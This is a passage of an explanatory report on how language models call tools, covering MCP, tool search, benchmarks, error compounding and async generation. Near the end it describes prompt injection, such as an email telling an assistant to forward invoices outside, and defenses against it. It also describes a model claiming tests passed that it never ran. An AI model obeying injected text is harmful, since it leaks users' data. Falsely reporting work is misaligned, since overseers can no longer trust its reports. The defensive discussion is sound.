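Building this design would require training data that shows when a need for information arises, which ordinary text doesn't contain. Cao also lists findings that would count against the design. For example, its revisions might introduce more errors than they fix, or an asynchronous autoregressive model might work as well and be simpler.

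The closest working system that Cao describes is DLLM-Searcher, a diffusion model that generates its search call early and continues reasoning while the search runs, though it still writes an ordinary, explicit call. Cao also cites an evaluation in which current diffusion models had trouble with exact tool formats and with feedback that arrives over time. Even if the design works, it can revise only text that nobody has used yet. Like any other model, a diffusion model can't change a sentence it has spoken or an email it has sent. For written answers, an autoregressive model can already get part of the benefit by correcting itself in its reasoning before it answers.

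### Where the pause comes from

AsyncReasoning and TML-Interaction-Small both take in new input while generating one token after another, which confirms that autoregressive generation does not require the pause. The software imposes the pause, but a model's training affects how well it performs without one.

Yandex Research acknowledges that models trained on turn-based interactions may handle partial or outdated information poorly, repeat work across streams, or misjudge when to wait. Qwen3-8B, for example, failed to pause on logic puzzles. In a test of monitoring system logs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at first spent so long on unrelated problems that it fell behind the incoming lines and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right. Adding a paragraph to its instructions fixed most of this, so not every such weakness requires new training.

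| Approach | What it changes | Evidence by late 2026 | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwild! Inference, AsyncReasoning, AsyncLLM | How the server arranges the KV cache | Tests on existing models, mostly Qwen | Anyone who runs an open-weight model, or the provider of a closed one |
| Interaction Models | Training data and the format of the sequence | One trained model, with tests by its developer | Companies that can train a large model |
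| Continuous Interaction Diffusion | The way the model generates | None, only a design and a plan for testing it | Nobody yet |

Customers of a closed model can't rearrange its cache, so they depend on what the provider offers, such as OpenAI's async option. Shared cache blocks also make serving harder. Yandex Research lists batching, memory management and token-level speculative decoding among the complications, and AsyncReasoning's implementation was efficient only for small batches. These complications could cancel some of the gain for an operator with many users.

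For most developers, the software approach is the practical place to start because it works with existing models. Training is likely to matter more for conversation, where a half-second delay is noticeable and good timing takes judgment. Yandex Research suggests that the two can also be combined.

### Tasks that need continuous input

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose a model reasons for g seconds without new input, and relevant changes occur at random, m seconds apart on average. The chance that something has changed before the model acts is

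1 − exp(−g / m)

If a model reasons for 30 seconds, the chance that its input changes in that time is about 5% when changes come every ten minutes on average, and more than 99% when they come every five seconds. Input changes quickly in speech, robotics and games. In the video game Doom, an action based on one image may be out of date by the time the agent takes it. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues therefore had one stream plan while another selected actions for each new image. The agent reacted much faster than one that reasoned before every action, and it kept the benefit of reasoning. They present this as a basic capability and don't claim that the agent plays especially well.

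Monitoring is an intermediate case. The log test had 34 tasks, such as detecting a memory leak. After the change to its instructions, an agent that read the entire log before answering got 21 right. The AsyncLLM agent got 19 right after reading an average of 55% of the log, with fewer than half as many runs of the model. Continuous input is therefore worth using here only if an early warning matters more than two extra correct diagnoses in 34.

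Most tool calls return information that the model requested and that usually stays the same while it reasons, such as a file, a database record or a finished test result. A coding agent that waits for its tests loses time but seldom acts on outdated information, unless someone else is editing the same files. Even a user's correction can often wait until the next tool result, which is only seconds away in a typical coding session.

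## How well general-purpose systems handle many tools by late 2026

Toolformer learned all five of its tools in training. A general-purpose assistant has to work with tools that other people wrote after its training ended, possibly thousands of them. It knows these tools only from the definitions in its context. Before generation stops for a call, the model has to pick the right tool from a long list or decide that it needs none. After the pause, it reads text that may come from a source nobody has checked.

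### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting an assistant to a service used to require custom code for each pairing, so 10 assistants and 50 services could require 500 separate connections. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 so that developers could adapt each assistant and each service only once, which in this example means 60 adaptations.

A service offers its tools through an MCP server. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and arguments. To run a tool, it sends a `tools/call` request. The harness translates between MCP messages and the model's own format for calls, so the model takes no direct part in this exchange.

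Anthropic later donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. The foundation grew from three projects to ten by October 2026, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026). One of the new projects is Open Responses, a common format for model interfaces that OpenAI based on its own interface and donated. It could make applications easier to move between providers, although one provider still couldn't use another's encrypted reasoning.

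The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure shows wide adoption but not the number of users.

The fifth and latest version of the specification is dated July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). It removes the session that client and server used to open before any call. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. If a tool has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session, because the model can carry an identifier in its context from one tool to another.

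Several other changes affect interruptions. Servers now list their tools in a fixed order. Tool definitions come near the beginning of the prompt, so if their order changed after a reconnection, the KV cache would be invalid for almost everything that follows. An extension called Tasks lets the harness start a long job and check on it periodically.

A tool can also stop partway through a call to ask the user something, such as whether to run a query that would delete data. The server returns a result marked `input_required` along with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. If a tool charges a card before it asks for the delivery address, the repeated call could charge the card again. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that protection against such repeats "is not directly enforced by MCP,"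 so each tool's developer has to provide it.

MCP covers only the connection between the harness and the tools. A wrong chat template or parser still causes the same failures, and the harness still controls whether generation stops. The protocol can't guarantee clear tool descriptions or trustworthy results, and it doesn't specify how a model should choose among the thousands of tools it makes available.

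### Definitions that crowd the context

The simplest harness puts every definition into the context at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the token counts for five common MCP servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | About 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | About 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | About 3,000 | 600 |
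| Grafana | 5 | About 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | About 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 58 | About 55,000 | 950 |

In a model whose key-value cache takes as much memory per token as Llama-3-70B's, these definitions would occupy 18 GB before the user typed anything. With prefix caching, the server doesn't have to process them again at every step, and conversations with the same tools can share the cached entries, but the model still attends to the definitions for every token it generates. Anthropic has seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

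Long tool lists also lead to wrong choices, especially between tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 of them.

Anthropic's remedy, from November 2025, is to let the model search for tools:

1. The developer sends all the definitions to Anthropic and marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`. The server keeps these out of the context.
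2. Claude starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer has left unmarked.
3. When Claude needs to work with GitHub, for example, it searches for "github".
4. The server adds the matching definitions, usually three to five, and Claude calls one of them.

The new definitions enter the context only after the search, so the cache for the earlier text stays valid. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the search cuts the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests on large tool libraries, it raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Both models are now old, and the stronger one gained less, so the search may help current models more by saving tokens than by improving accuracy.

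A search is itself a tool call, so it adds an interruption. It can also miss a tool whose description uses different words from the query. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded and says that search brings little benefit with fewer than ten tools. Anthropic's *tool search* describes the feature as on by default in the company's kit for building agents.

A model can find the right tool and still call it incorrectly. For example, a schema can require a date as text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". When Anthropic added a few sample calls to its tool definitions, accuracy on complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90%, though the samples made the definitions longer.

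### Small models and large catalogs

Long tool lists reduce accuracy more in small models. Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, collected 443 functions from BFCL and gave open-weight models 200 requests. Each model was tested with all 443 definitions (about 60,000 tokens) and with only ten, picked by a search program. The table shows how often the model named the right function.

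| Model | All 443 tools (%) | Ten retrieved tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 91.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 87.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5 | 84.5 | 82.0 |

The two smallest Llama models usually failed to produce a valid call when given the full list of tools. With ten tools, the 8-billion-parameter model matched the 70-billion-parameter one. The right tool was easy to find by search, though, because requests often shared words with the function's description. Caldeira warns that company catalogs are messier, and that a user may ask to "nudge the KYC file" when the right tool is called `case_update_v3`.

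Many requests also need more than one tool. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained Qwen3 models to handle such requests. The model first splits the request into steps, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. For each step, BM25, a standard keyword search method, returns up to 15 candidate tools, and the model selects one.

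After fine-tuning on examples from Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters, the team used reinforcement learning. A plan earns a reward based on how well its steps work as search queries. If a request needs N tools, the plan has n steps, and c of the steps retrieve a different needed tool, with the i-th of them at rank ρᵢ in its list, then

precision = c / n

recall = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/ρᵢ

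and the reward is F1, the combination of the two that also appears in Moonshot AI's test. Suppose a request needs two tools and the plan has three steps, one of them useless. If the other two retrieve their tools at ranks 1 and 2, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.75 and the reward is 0.71. The selection stage earns a reward only for choosing exactly the right tool.

The table gives the share of requests for which the model chose exactly the right set of tools. For Llama-4-Maverick, it shows the best result among the prompting methods the team tried. Training used only ToolBench G3, so the other columns measure transfer to new tools.

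| Model | ToolBench G3 | ToolBench G2 | Gorilla | CRAFT | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick, prompted | 30.6 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 47.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.5 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.5 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 72.8 |

The trained model beat a much larger one on four of the five collections, which suggests that choosing tools is partly a general skill. It lost on the fifth, TaskBench, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that splitting up a request takes some knowledge of the field. The larger model dates from April 2025 and was not trained for the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Llama-4-Maverick also helped decide which tools counted as correct.

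Even so, 41.5% is low for a step that comes before any tool has run. This is partly because the measure requires every tool in the set to be right. If a model gets each of three tools right 75% of the time, it gets all three right only 42% of the time. The method also assumes that no step needs another's result, which rules out the chains of calls that cause the most interruptions.

### What the benchmarks measure

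Tool-use scores depend on which part of the job a test covers. On a typical BFCL item, the model receives a request and a short list of functions, and a program compares its call with an answer key without running the call. With the right parser, even a small model such as Qwen2.5-Coder gets nearly all of the easiest items right. Patel and colleagues' tests showed that models still differ on the harder parts.

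In τ²-bench, the model talks to a simulated customer and must follow a company's rules while it looks things up and changes records. MiniMax-M2 already scored 87, which left little room to rank stronger models. The test gives each agent a small, fixed set of tools, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find the right tools in a large catalog.

Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas come closer to general-purpose use. Their tasks run across several real applications or MCP servers, and the model has to work out which tools to use and in what order. A failure can come from the search for tools, the arguments, the order of the calls or the harness. Mavrin's work on gpt-oss shows how much the harness can matter. The model kept calling a file-editing tool that the harness didn't have. Scores on these benchmarks therefore measure the model and its harness together.

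### A hundred calls in a row

People often argue that small errors make long runs of tool calls hopeless. If each call succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one, then the chance that n calls all succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per call, 100 calls have only about a 37% chance of all succeeding.

The assumption about repair matters most. If the model notices and corrects a share r of its errors, the chance becomes

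(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p at 99%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 calls (%) | Success over 500 calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 61 | 8 |
| 90% | 90 | 61 |
| 99% | 99 | 95 |

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

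Suppose a 27-hour task takes 500 calls. Without repair, a model that gets 99% of its calls right would complete fewer than one such task in a hundred. A model that completes half of them can leave harmful mistakes in at most 0.14% of its calls. Either it makes far fewer mistakes than one in a hundred, or at least 86% of its mistakes get repaired or do no harm.

Errors also depend on one another. In Patel and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5's performance collapsed suddenly on the longest lists of JSON calls, whereas independent errors would have produced a gradual decline.

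The risk of failure still compounds over longer tasks. If a model fails at a constant rate over time, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. The last figure is only an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision needs the 99% figure much more than the 50% one.

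Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Naam compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by the method alone.

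A plausible explanation is that coding agents can repair their mistakes. An agent that breaks something gets an error message or a failed test and can try again, but much real work gives no such signal. METR's results fit this explanation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Agents also score substantially lower when METR judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

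For a system with many tools, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. If the model calls a nonexistent function, it gets an error and can correct the call at the next step. But if it looks up the wrong customer named Smith, it gets a valid record, and every later call may build on that record.

### When to call and when to answer

A general-purpose model also has to know when it doesn't need a tool. Let p_own be the chance that it answers correctly by itself, p_tool the chance with the tool, V the value of a correct answer and c the cost of the call in time and money. A call is worthwhile if

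(p_tool − p_own) · V > c

p_own is close to one for the capital of France and close to zero for today's temperature in Paris. For questions between these extremes, the model has to estimate how reliable its memory is, and it has to learn to do this in training.

Early training methods didn't teach models when not to use a tool. *Toolformer* trained its model on calls that had helped, and *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024) notes that a model can hardly learn when to hold back from such positive examples alone. Reinforcement learning can penalize useless calls, but it needs a well-chosen reward. In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025), models rewarded only for completing the task called tools too often, while those rewarded only for the precision of their calls left tasks unfinished. A reward that balanced the two worked better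 than either alone.

Unneeded calls cost more than time. They can also lower accuracy, as they did for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions.

The opposite failure is claiming to have used a tool that never ran. A model can generate "I ran the tests and they all pass" without having called anything, because the decoding process doesn't check the text against the record of calls. Such sentences are common in training data, where they usually follow real test runs. The harness records every call it runs, so it can catch the plainest cases by checking whether the record contains any test command. A model that ran half the tests and reports on all of them is harder to catch. For important claims, an application can display the tool's output next to the model's summary.

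### Instructions hidden in tool results

When a user asks an assistant to summarize new emails, one email might contain an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the email in the same sequence of tokens, with no separate input for commands. It learns only through training to treat the text between a tool result's markers as information rather than instructions.

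Ordinary software can avoid this problem. A program can send a command and a user's data to a database separately, so the database never executes the data. A language model has to read the email to summarize it, and reading it allows the email to influence the model.

Security risk grows with the number of tools. Any tool that returns outside text can expose the model to malicious instructions, and tools that send data, delete it or make payments can do damage. With MCP, the tool definitions may come from unknown third parties and can also contain hidden instructions.

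Compounding works in the attacker's favor here. Suppose a model resists 99% of attacks, independently each time. The chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An attacker can also reword the text until it works, then reuse it against everyone with the same model. A low success rate per attempt is therefore weak protection for an agent that reads web pages all day.

Defenses inside the model's context reduce that rate. Developers train models to ignore instructions in tool results and use filters to detect suspicious text. Guarding against spelled-out control tokens, as vLLM's code for Kimi K3 does, stops a page from faking a user's message but not from persuading the model in plain words.

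Defenses outside the model still work if the model is fooled. The harness can withhold tools that a task doesn't need, ask the user before an action with lasting effects, or restrict where data may go. In an example from Anthropic, it replaces customers' email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model receives them, and restores the real values only when it passes them to another tool. The same mechanism can enforce fixed rules about which tools may receive which data.

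Such limits make an assistant less general. One that can read any email but never send anything is safe from the invoice attack but can't reply to messages. Asking the user to confirm actions helps only if the user reads each request, which becomes less likely when there are dozens a day. An application can keep most of its usefulness by reserving the strictest rules for tasks that combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out.

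### What belongs in weights and what in tools

Tool calls interrupt generation, add tokens and expose the model to hostile text, which raises the question of how much a model should know without them. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares memorizing facts in a model's parameters with learning to look them up.

A fact here consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "United Kingdom". A type of model can learn a family of datasets if, for every dataset in the family, some setting of its parameters recalls all the facts. The first theorem is that without a tool, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.

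A counting argument shows why. Suppose there are a million people and each could come from any of 200 countries. That allows 200 to the power of 1,000,000 different datasets, and each needs a different setting of the parameters. Telling them apart takes

1,000,000 · log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 million bits

or at least 480,000 parameters of 16 bits each. Twice as many people require twice as many parameters.

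The second theorem is that a transformer of fixed size can answer questions about any number of people if it has a suitable lookup tool. It only has to copy the name and the attribute into a query, then copy the value from the result into its answer.

The experiments support both theorems. In a talk on *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Odonnat (2026) presents results for small models trained from scratch on up to about 100,000 facts. Without a tool, the model size needed for 95% recall grew in line with the number of facts. With a database, the required size stopped growing after a certain point. Models that trained with the database on only a few facts still memorized them. With more facts, they switched to writing queries and could then answer from databases they had not been trained on.

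The team also fine-tuned existing Llama and SmolLM models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 new facts. Memorizing facts took many more training steps than learning to use the tool. It also lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the tool-using models' scores held steady.

*T1* (2025) reaches a similar result for checking sums. A small model that memorizes which sums of two numbers below M are correct must store an amount of information that grows with M³, while a model with a calculator needs to store none. This bound doesn't apply to a model that learns the rule for addition, since it doesn't need to memorize the sums.

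The theorems concern how much a model can store, and they assume that the database is complete and correct. They also leave out the time each lookup takes. A model can use a fact in its weights at any token without pausing, but it has to wait for a database to respond. The lower bound is also weaker for related facts. In another experiment by the team, models needed fewer parameters as the facts became more correlated, because a pattern takes less space than a list. Much useful knowledge, such as grammar or how programs usually fail, consists of patterns.

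A model also needs knowledge to use tools, because it has to know what to search for and recognize an implausible result. Hao, Jin and colleagues, in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, attribute many failures in multi-step tasks to missing knowledge about the tools. They found that knowledge of specific cases helped reliably, but abstract knowledge about a user's intentions helped little. A model that always practices with a calculator may never learn to do the sums itself, which is a problem when the calculator is unavailable.

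Some researchers also dispute the claim that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. *From Style to Facts* reports a large set of experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 and argues that success depends on identifiable conditions rather than on whether the training teaches facts or a style. This weakens the case against having a model memorize a modest number of stable facts, but the total number it can memorize is still limited.

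The two positions mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. Facts that are numerous, private or quick to change belong in tools, because no model can hold them all and retraining can't keep up with them. A model can use language, reasoning and widely used facts without interrupting generation if they are stored in its weights, so they belong there.

Knowledge of the tools themselves is a harder case. *TInR* (2026) trains a model to remember a large set of tools so that their documentation doesn't have to be in the context. But services change their tools often, and *LLMs in the Imaginarium* points out that a model would also have to unlearn the ones that no longer exist. Memorization could be worthwhile for a company that constantly uses a few stable tools. A general-purpose system is better suited to the kind of training Zhou and colleagues used, which teaches the model to choose tools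 from descriptions in a catalog that anyone can update.
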